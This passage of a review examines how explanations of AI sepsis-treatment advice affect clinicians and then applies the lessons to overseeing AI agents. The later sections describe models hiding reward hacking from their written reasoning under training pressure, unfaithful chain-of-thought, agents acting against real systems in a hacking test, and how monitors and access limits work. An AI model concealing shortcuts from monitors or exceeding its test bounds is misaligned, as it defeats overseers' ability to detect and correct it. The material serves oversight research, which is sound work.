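| Imitation error (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises steadily by about 10% |

MedDT had the better standard scores but treated patients less intensively as they appeared sicker. If a language model had justified one of MedDT's higher doses by citing a high lactate, the reason would have sounded right but been the opposite of how MedDT responded on average. Ren and Liao attribute the pattern to dying patients whose doctors had moved to comfort care and reduced their drugs. This is plausible, but the study couldn't confirm it because the records don't label these patients. HCT-RL's response agrees with the guidelines, which is reassuring but doesn't show that patients treated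 under it would do better.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested written reasons in a similar way. Six language models answered 150 medical exam questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted each concept from the question and asked again, and the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

This figure could understate or overstate faithfulness. If low blood pressure and high lactate would each justify a vasopressor, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Answers can also change without any deletion, and the least consistent model gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones after a deletion (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify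 them afterwards, but wrong answers may have been less stable to begin with.

A fair test therefore needs controls. Researchers should run the unchanged case several times, change a measurement that the explanation doesn't mention, and change the cited measurements both separately and together. They should also record how far the preference moves, as well as whether the dose changes. R-LLMC's exact probabilities are useful for measuring this movement. If lowering the man's lactate from 4 to 2 only reduces the probability of a higher norepinephrine dose from 83% to 80%, lactate was hardly the reason for the recommendation. The same test works for a SHAP chart, where changing the measurement with the largest share of the gap should change the gap most.

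Language models are unreliable when asked what would have changed their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when models had to give the smallest change to the input that would alter their answer, the change was usually too small to do so. Without that restriction, their changes did alter the answer but were much larger than necessary. A doctor who relied on such a response could misjudge how much a patient's data would have to change to alter the model's recommendation.

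Rationales written after the policy chooses a dose need another test, in which researchers keep the patient the same and change the dose to be justified. If the rationale for giving two litres of fluid is worded as confidently as the rationale for giving none, that confidence is not evidence for either choice. The published test of R-LLMC's rationales can't detect this problem because it kept the dose for each decision fixed.

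## How explanations changed clinicians' decisions

In experiments so far, explanations have made clinicians more confident in AI advice but haven't clearly changed prescriptions more than the advice alone. There is also no good evidence that explanations help intensive-care doctors catch unsafe advice. How much doctors trust recommendations, how often they follow them, and how well they tell good ones from bad can each change without the others.

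### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians at one American hospital system. Fifteen were senior doctors, and the rest were trainee specialists or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each clinician considered four real past patients while thinking aloud, and chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers picked moments when the AI Clinician's advice differed from what most past clinicians had done.

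The clinicians saw no advice for the first patient and the recommended doses in words for the second. For the third, the display added a SHAP chart of five measurements. For the fourth, it replaced that chart with one showing five possible treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen each.

On seven-point scales, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their confidence in their own final choice didn't change significantly. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of the increase in ratings may have come from getting used to the software.

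The clinicians' choices changed much less than their ratings. They agreed fully with the software about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its advice. With 24 decisions per display, that is a difference of two decisions. But they also chose the treatment that most senior doctors had chosen unaided less often, 50% of the time with AI compared with 63% without it. In the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from this majority choice, they matched the software completely only six times. The advice may therefore have influenced people who didn't follow it, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

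The recordings show how this could happen. Seven clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or ignored it, depending on how certain they already were. The other twelve negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying others. One of them didn't object to a small dose of norepinephrine, but would have given fluid first and added norepinephrine a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded. A hospital that logs only "accepted" or "overridden" would misdescribe that decision. Seniority didn't seem to predict which group a clinician fell into.

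The clinicians also wanted information that the displays didn't give them. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising his legs or using ultrasound to see whether he would benefit from more fluid. Some wanted to know how ill the patient looked. The software can't supply this because the records don't contain it.

Developers could more easily meet some of the other requests. The clinicians wanted realistic doses, and one compared a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". For unstable patients, they wanted to decide again after an hour or two. Eight expected the advice to follow the usual guidelines, and some lost faith in it when it recommended a vasopressor before fluid. Several said their trust would depend on published evidence that the software improved outcomes, which no explanation of a single dose could provide.

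In addition, the SHAP chart explained only why the software had assigned the patient to one of its 750 states, while the clinicians wanted to know why the policy recommended fluids in that state. One of them couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measurement related to kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

### Doses with and without an explanation

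Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, ran a larger experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. In each case, the doctor saw the patient's data, either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's advice, or that advice with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

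| Added information | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to doctors who saw only the patient's data, and those in the two AI rows were statistically significant. For a 70 kg man, the change in vasopressor is about 3.5 micrograms a minute. Some of each figure is probably due to chance, because the researchers counted differences in either direction, and two groups of doctors with identical information would also differ somewhat. But chance affects both AI rows, and adding the explanation made no visible difference.

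The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't use a questionnaire to predict which display will affect prescribing. For the same reason, the favourable ratings that clinicians gave to readable systems such as POETREE and Delphi may show what doctors like or find clear, but are poor evidence of what doctors would do.

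The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for his state. This showed how the patient was typical, but not why typical patients should get that dose. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or that the advice alone had already changed the doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them. Some doctors objected that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The researchers see this as a dilemma, because a policy based on a real but unfamiliar pattern might get the same reaction.

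The advice reduced variation in doses between doctors when the recommended dose was lower than they usually gave, and increased it when the recommended dose was higher.

### A more elaborate explanation

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a deep learning model's insulin doses that covered the joint effects of pairs of measurements as well as the effects of single ones. Three specialists also helped the developers add constraints based on medical knowledge. The study counts against the reply, which defenders of explanation might make, that researchers have tried only simple explanations.

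Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured error as the difference from a dose set by an expert panel.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
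| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the first row to the last was statistically significant and came mainly from the four junior clinicians. The explanation itself contributed 0.12 units, which was not significant. Most insulin pens deliver whole units, so a gain that small would rarely change an injection. The clinicians also saw the same patients in every round, with the explanation always last, so practice may account for some of the gain in accuracy and confidence.

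The medical constraints can make the explanations less faithful to the dosing model. They discouraged explanations that, for instance, gave a fall in blood glucose as a reason for more insulin. With all the constraints in place, experts considered 74.3% of explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model did respond to glucose in the wrong direction, the constraint would tend to hide the error from the doctor by giving a sensible reason for the dose.

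He and colleagues also replaced the explanations with randomly shuffled ones in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians, so they were evidently reading the explanations and not just noticing that one was there. However, the researchers calculated benefit from both accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who reasonably became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would lower the score.

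### Stopping unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed AI advice with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

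The researchers invented the advice themselves. Each doctor saw safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, as in the earlier safety rules for the AI Clinician.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The 92% reported in the paper's abstract also includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but nobody tested that. The doctors would therefore not have stopped about 13 unsafe recommendations themselves, and in about six of these cases they didn't ask for help either. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%), so this safeguard depends on having someone senior to ask, including at night.

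The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations. That may be sensible caution, since nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, but it would reduce the benefit of a good policy. In the simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they stopped.

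Doctors might well catch fewer errors on a real ward. In the simulation they had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the software on live patients, and had to answer a direct question about stopping each dose. The FDA is concerned about automation bias mainly when decisions are made in a hurry. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a doctor who spots those could easily accept a less obvious mistake, such as advice to leave the norepinephrine unchanged for the man with pneumonia.

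Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's resistance to an unsafe dose. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to accept a dose they had intended to stop.

### Whether doctors used the explanations

Every doctor in the simulation saw explanations, so we can't tell from the results how many unsafe doses they would have caught without explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in the eye movements of the 19 doctors with usable recordings. If doctors rely on explanations to work out what is wrong with a recommendation, we would expect them to look at the explanations more when the recommendation is unsafe.

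The screen showed four explanations at once: a sentence comparing the recommended dose's Q-value with the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the policy. The doctors' eyes paused on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. They paused on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. In the full report on the simulation, Festor and colleagues add that doctors didn't spend longer looking back at the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe.

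The researchers conclude that the explanations showed no sign of protecting doctors from bad advice. This fairly describes the results, but it is weak evidence that explanations can't help. The average for the explanations rose by a quarter, and the study was too small to tell whether the rise was due to chance. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them closely couldn't have learned from them what was wrong with the unsafe dose.

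As in the 2023 experiment, doctors' reports didn't match their behavior. They gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the doctors who rated an explanation highly didn't look at it more. They gave the influential past cases, shown as three training examples on a screen, only 1.4, although doctors may like the idea of learning from similar patients.

Studies of other medical decisions are also discouraging. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without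 a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Citations seem to have made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right, though the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more general study of reliance on AI advice, reports a similar but much smaller effect for written explanations. People followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If most of the advice is good, an explanation that makes people follow all advice slightly more often will improve their results, even if they are no better at recognising bad advice.

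The effect of explanations probably also depends on expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Results from lay people may therefore overstate the risk for specialists.

### Cues for the doctor's own reasoning

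The displays in these experiments mostly gave doctors an answer and then reasons for it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead studied how separate pieces of information, or cues, affect a doctor's thinking, an approach close to the one Sokol and colleagues recommend. Sivaraman's team observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 trainee specialists to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases, three with AI displays and one without. The displays combined eight kinds of cue.

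| Cue | What the trainees did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | No observed influence |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at signs that seemed to conflict |
| The patient's predicted risk | Felt more confident, or tried a small treatment first to learn more |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between plans, or accepted that several were reasonable |
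| How often past doctors chose a treatment | Reconsidered a plan that few doctors had chosen |
| Whether past doctors agreed on one treatment | Felt reassured, or switched to the common choice |
| Mention of a possible treatment | Considered something they might have overlooked |
| Recommended treatment | Accepted, adapted or rejected it |

Simply mentioning a treatment could have a large effect. For a man who probably had too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 trainees whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of the 12 did so. Only one of the six trainees who saw no AI display considered them.

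A warning about an unusual feature could also lead trainees away from the treatment the software favoured. One display highlighted a woman's history of heart valve disease, normally a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five trainees who saw this checked further, decided the problem had resolved, and became more willing to give her fluid, although the software favoured giving none.

The first row of the table may help explain the result of the 2023 prescribing experiment. The explanation there also consisted of features on which the patient was typical, and these trainees apparently did not find such information useful. They paid more attention to what was unusual about a patient.

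The trainees said that for difficult cases they wanted "true data", meaning concrete statistics about relevant patients. This is reasonable, but statistics from the records used to train the policy are as prone to confounding as the policy's own estimates.

The study had only five or six trainees for each combination of patient and display, so it can suggest how cues work but can't measure their effects reliably. The researchers also didn't score the quality of the decisions.

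### When most of the advice is poor

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used software that estimated the risk of death for 12 combinations of fluid or diuretic treatment and vasopressors, based on similar past patients. On 6,928 past patients, the software's treatment choices had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' choices. This advantage disappeared in some groups of complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

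The researchers then recruited 228 American critical-care physicians for an online experiment with six complicated cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment for each patient. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. For one randomly chosen case, they got no advice.

| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
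|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation scored significantly higher than those who saw options to avoid. They also scored about nine percentage points higher than physicians without advice, but this difference was not quite significant (P = 0.077). Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians overcame poor recommendations, scoring far above the 31.8% they would have got by always following them. However, physicians who ignored the software would presumably have scored about 47%, so much of that gap reflects their own judgement.

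Partial acceptance of the advice may explain the possible extra gain. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% among those who hadn't seen it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which is over-reliance. But when the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it also seemed to choose neighbouring treatments more often (38.8% versus 25.5%, P = 0.09), such as the same fluid plan with one level more vasopressor. Experts were far more likely to rate these neighbouring treatments optimal than treatments further from the advice. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

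The lists of options didn't produce this benefit. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". American law makes it easier to sell a list of options without review, but that format may not help doctors most.

Warnings need less data than recommendations, but a mistaken warning can still steer physicians away from the right treatment. When the software warned against a treatment that was actually good, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

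### The missing comparison

To find out whether explanations help doctors catch bad advice, researchers need to show some doctors the advice with an explanation and others the advice alone. They also need a standard for judging the treatment the doctors choose. Most of the dosing experiments had either the comparison or the standard, but not both.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Same advice with and without an explanation? | Standard for good treatment |
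|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) | 24 | Yes, in a fixed order | None |
| Nagendran and colleagues (2023) | 86 | Yes | None |
| Festor and colleagues (2025) | 38 | No | Extreme doses count as unsafe |
| He and colleagues (2026) | 8 | Yes, in a fixed order | Expert panel |
| Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) | 228 | No, it compared forms of advice | Expert panel |

The insulin study had both, but it had only eight clinicians, and its deliberate errors were in the explanations, not in the recommended doses.

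None of these experiments measured patients' outcomes. The cases were simulated or came from old records, and most participants made one decision per patient, without seeing how the patient responded. Working conditions may also matter. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed nine clinicians and nurses in London about how shift timing, seniority and shared responsibility affect whether staff follow a sepsis tool, and a 45-minute experiment can't reproduce most of these conditions.

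Better explanations might still work. Doctors haven't had a fair chance to use one that accurately describes why the policy ranked one dose above the next best, shows how few similar patients received that dose, and lists the information the software lacks. But the insulin study gives little reason to expect a large effect from added detail alone. Detail also takes time to read, and physicians in the online sepsis experiment typically took 106 seconds to decide on each case.

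A better experiment would be feasible. Researchers could give doctors good and bad advice, with and without explanations generated by the actual policy, and report the results for each kind of advice separately. The bad advice should include plausible mistakes, such as leaving the norepinephrine unchanged for a patient with mottled skin. If doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations without an explanation, detecting a rise to 92% would take roughly 210 unsafe recommendations in each group, or somewhat more if each doctor sees several. The simulation had 76 unsafe recommendations in total, but the online experiment recruited 228 physicians in under two months.

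## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes many actions toward a goal with limited supervision. For example, an agent asked to fix a software fault might read the files, change the code and run the tests, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that agents may work in settings such as financial services and critical national infrastructure.

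Like AI agents, learned treatment policies choose long sequences of actions for reasons that people find hard to check, so some of what researchers have learned about them may apply to agents. The main difference is that many agents act without anyone's approval, while nearly all the treatment policies only advised a doctor, who signed the order. People therefore have to decide beforehand what an agent may do and which of its actions someone will review.

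### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine now has software with this kind of delegated authority. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah is the first US state to let AI do this without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). However, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

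After a patient confirms his identity on a website, the chatbot asks about his prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor from Doctronic's telehealth service.

A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees Doctronic's renewal programme. Utah's medical licensing board found out about the programme through news reports, according to its head, and in March, 11 of its members asked the state to stop it. Perrone describes who reviews the renewals but mentions no rule about what Doctronic must record for each one. To check a renewal afterwards, a reviewer would need at least the patient's answers, the database result, the software version and the reason the software did not involve a doctor.

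After the switch to automatic renewals, doctors will still see the patients whom the chatbot transfers, but not the ones it wrongly treats as routine. The head of Utah's AI office says that Doctronic has been overly cautious so far, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. This is mildly reassuring, but the dangerous error is to renew a drug that the patient should no longer take. To detect such errors, doctors would have to review a random sample of the automatic renewals and find out what happened to those patients.

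The head of the licensing board gives the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient who doesn't know he has an ulcer could answer every question honestly and still get the drug. The ulcer would then be missing from the chatbot's information, just as mottled skin was missing from the hospital records in the norepinephrine example.

There is little published evidence about how well the software handles renewals. The company's one paper tested diagnosis instead, and Doctronic's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Utah has released some initial data on the pilot, and Doctronic plans to publish studies later in 2026.

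The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The federal exemption for decision support covers software that advises a health professional, so it is unlikely to help them once renewals are automatic.

### Actions with little precedent

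An agent's log, like a hospital's records, contains little evidence about rare actions. Suppose an agent has taken 10,000 actions without causing serious harm. If its future actions resemble its past ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 will cause serious harm. But if only five of those actions involved deleting a customer database, all of them appropriate, we can only be 95% confident that the error rate for such deletions is below about 45%. This is an inference from medicine and simple statistics, not a result from tests of agents.

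Agents are easier to test than treatment policies, however, because developers can rerun them in a test environment. A developer can put an agent in 300 copies of a situation where deleting the database would seem useful but be wrong, whereas nobody can treat the man with pneumonia 300 times. If the agent never deletes the database, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate in that situation is below about 1%. The developer can also test the same agent they intend to release, which avoids the problems of using importance weights to estimate its performance from somebody else's actions.

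Those 300 runs are evidence only about situations like the one tested. A result can depend heavily on the test. The ventilation policy DeepVent, for example, looked good on past records but poor on digital twins. An agent's developer also has to judge whether a simulated company, with invented customers and a copy of the database, is close enough to a real one for the test results to apply.

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during the runs and reconsidered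 the design of the tests. These precautions are sensible, but restricting internet access also makes the tests less realistic. Medical researchers face a similar choice between simulated patients, whom a treatment policy can't hurt, and real ones, who provide better evidence.

### Approving one step at a time

A developer might require a person to approve each of an agent's actions. There is some evidence from medicine to doubt that this works when the person is busy, though it is less direct than the evidence on the problem of rare actions. Physicians in the Shanghai insulin trial adopted nearly every recommendation, but the software may have been right, and the doctors in the simulated ward were not in a hurry. The belief that hurried doctors do little to check recommendations is based more on regulators' judgement and general research on automation bias than on experiments with treatment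 policies.

Simple arithmetic makes the concern plausible for agents too. Physicians in the online sepsis experiment typically took 106 seconds to decide on a case. If an agent takes 200 steps in an hour, a person who spent that long on each step would need almost six hours to review them. The doctors in the simulated ward would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If all 200 steps were safe, someone equally cautious would still interrupt the agent about 58 times, and might well start approving steps without reading them. These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict anyone's behaviour, because software developers are not intensive-care doctors and most of an agent's steps are simpler than a sepsis case.

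Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with this partly by making overseers aware of automation bias. Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would probably help more. A person who had to approve only file deletions and payments could read each request properly.

Developers also use software to choose what people review. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or ask for human review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful steps and 1% of the others. A person then has about 109 steps to review instead of 10,000. Nine of those are harmful, and one harmful step goes unflagged. About eleven in twelve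 warnings are false alarms, a problem familiar to hospitals from the alarms on bedside monitors.

Anyone who relies on such a monitor needs evidence that it works. A developer can get some evidence by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones, then counting how many the monitor flags and how many of those the human reviewer stops. A similar experiment would settle whether explanations help doctors catch bad advice, but the test is easier to run on agents because the developer does not have to find a patient or doctor for each trial. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their effectiveness and limits well.

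### Reasons written before the action

A table of Q-values contains no reasons, and the rationales for sepsis treatment were written after the treatment was chosen. Many agents instead write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act, and their next action can depend on that text. Unlike a rationale written afterwards, the chain of thought may therefore record part of what produced the action.

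OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's reasoning may be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. For example, if an agent writes that it will change the tests because it can't make the code pass them, a monitor doesn't have to infer this from the edited files.

But the stated reason may still not be the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested language models by asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that the models leaned toward one answer and justified it afterwards. These contradictions occurred at rates of up to 13% in commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%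 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which both reason at length before answering. The low rates are encouraging, but the test detects only unfaithful reasoning that leads to a contradiction. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also tests faithfulness in models that write out their reasoning, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

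| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting only the terms would have suggested that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions. The number it mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Most of the 61% fall in the terms therefore seems to reflect more guarded wording rather than a drop in the shortcuts it mentioned. This calculation is rough because signs of hacking are not a count of hacks.

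This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The medical constraints on explanations in the insulin study by He and colleagues raised a milder version of the same problem. Google's result is stronger evidence because the researchers could compare what the model wrote with what it did. In both cases, people made the reasons look better, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for better decisions.

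Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how several stages of development affect two abilities. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. A model that can do this may leave out the reason that determined its answer because it doesn't need to write it down. Models were better at this if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also improved it. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, for instance by following an instruction about how to write it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve this ability.

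Neither ability directly measures how well a monitor works. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasons, just as a doctor who could dose norepinephrine from habit may still write a full note. OpenAI acknowledges that both are imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report more generally that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

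The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

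Here H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a monitor initially thinks an agent is equally likely to delete a file or keep it, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the agent's reasoning lets the monitor predict the choice with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

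An agent's stated reasoning can predict an action without explaining it, though. "I will raise the norepinephrine because lactate is high" correctly predicts the increase even if lactate had nothing to do with the choice. That is enough for a monitor that only has to block a dangerous action in time, but not for an investigator who wants to know whether the agent would do the same with a different patient.

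Because developers can rerun agents, they can test the reasons agents give. If an agent writes that it deleted a file because it was a duplicate, they can restore the file, change it so it is no longer a duplicate, and run the agent again several times to see whether it still deletes the file. Ren and Liao did much the same with lactate and two sepsis policies. Overseers could routinely run this check after any serious action, without having to trust the written reasoning. They shouldn't treat the absence of an admission as evidence that nothing is wrong. By the end of Google's training run, a monitor that relied on the model's own mentions of its shortcuts could have caught at most 63.6% of them.

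### Limits on what an agent can do

A hospital can prove that a decision tree never recommends the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure, whatever the reasons for its other recommendations. Utah's pilot sets a similar limit by letting the chatbot renew only the 190 drugs on a list. An auditor can compare the renewals with the list without knowing how the chatbot works. When people raised safety concerns, officials could tighten the limit by removing several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

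The list can't show whether a permitted drug still suits the patient. The head of the licensing board says that after six months, he often finds that a patient's medical history or situation has changed. Utah could add another checkable limit, such as refusing automatic renewal to patients a doctor hasn't examined in the past six months. This would probably catch more unsuitable renewals than a better explanation of each one, but it would also send more patients to doctors and make the service less convenient.

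Limits are harder to write for a general-purpose agent because it can write commands and emails, and no one can list all the actions that allows. The AI Clinician had 25 possible actions in each of 750 states, so someone could check every recommendation it might make. With a general-purpose agent, a rule against deleting a file may not prevent it from overwriting the file with an empty one, and whoever writes the rule can't be sure they have thought of every other way to get the same result.

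Restricting what the agent can reach is therefore safer than listing the commands it mustn't use. If the agent has no password for the customer database, it doesn't matter how many ways there are to delete the database. AISI's tighter controls on internet access follow the same principle. A written instruction is weaker because it is only one of the inputs to the model's decisions, much as the rules were for the sepsis policy Delphi. This lesson for agents is also mainly an inference from medicine and ordinary computer security, and developers should test it by trying to get an agent past its limits in a closed environment.

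Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. A cap of $100 per payment still allows an agent to spend $5,000 in fifty payments. One of the safety rules for the AI Clinician addressed this problem because it covered the fluid a patient had already accumulated as well as the next dose. Developers can likewise limit an agent's total spending, or the number of records it may change before a person has to review the changes.
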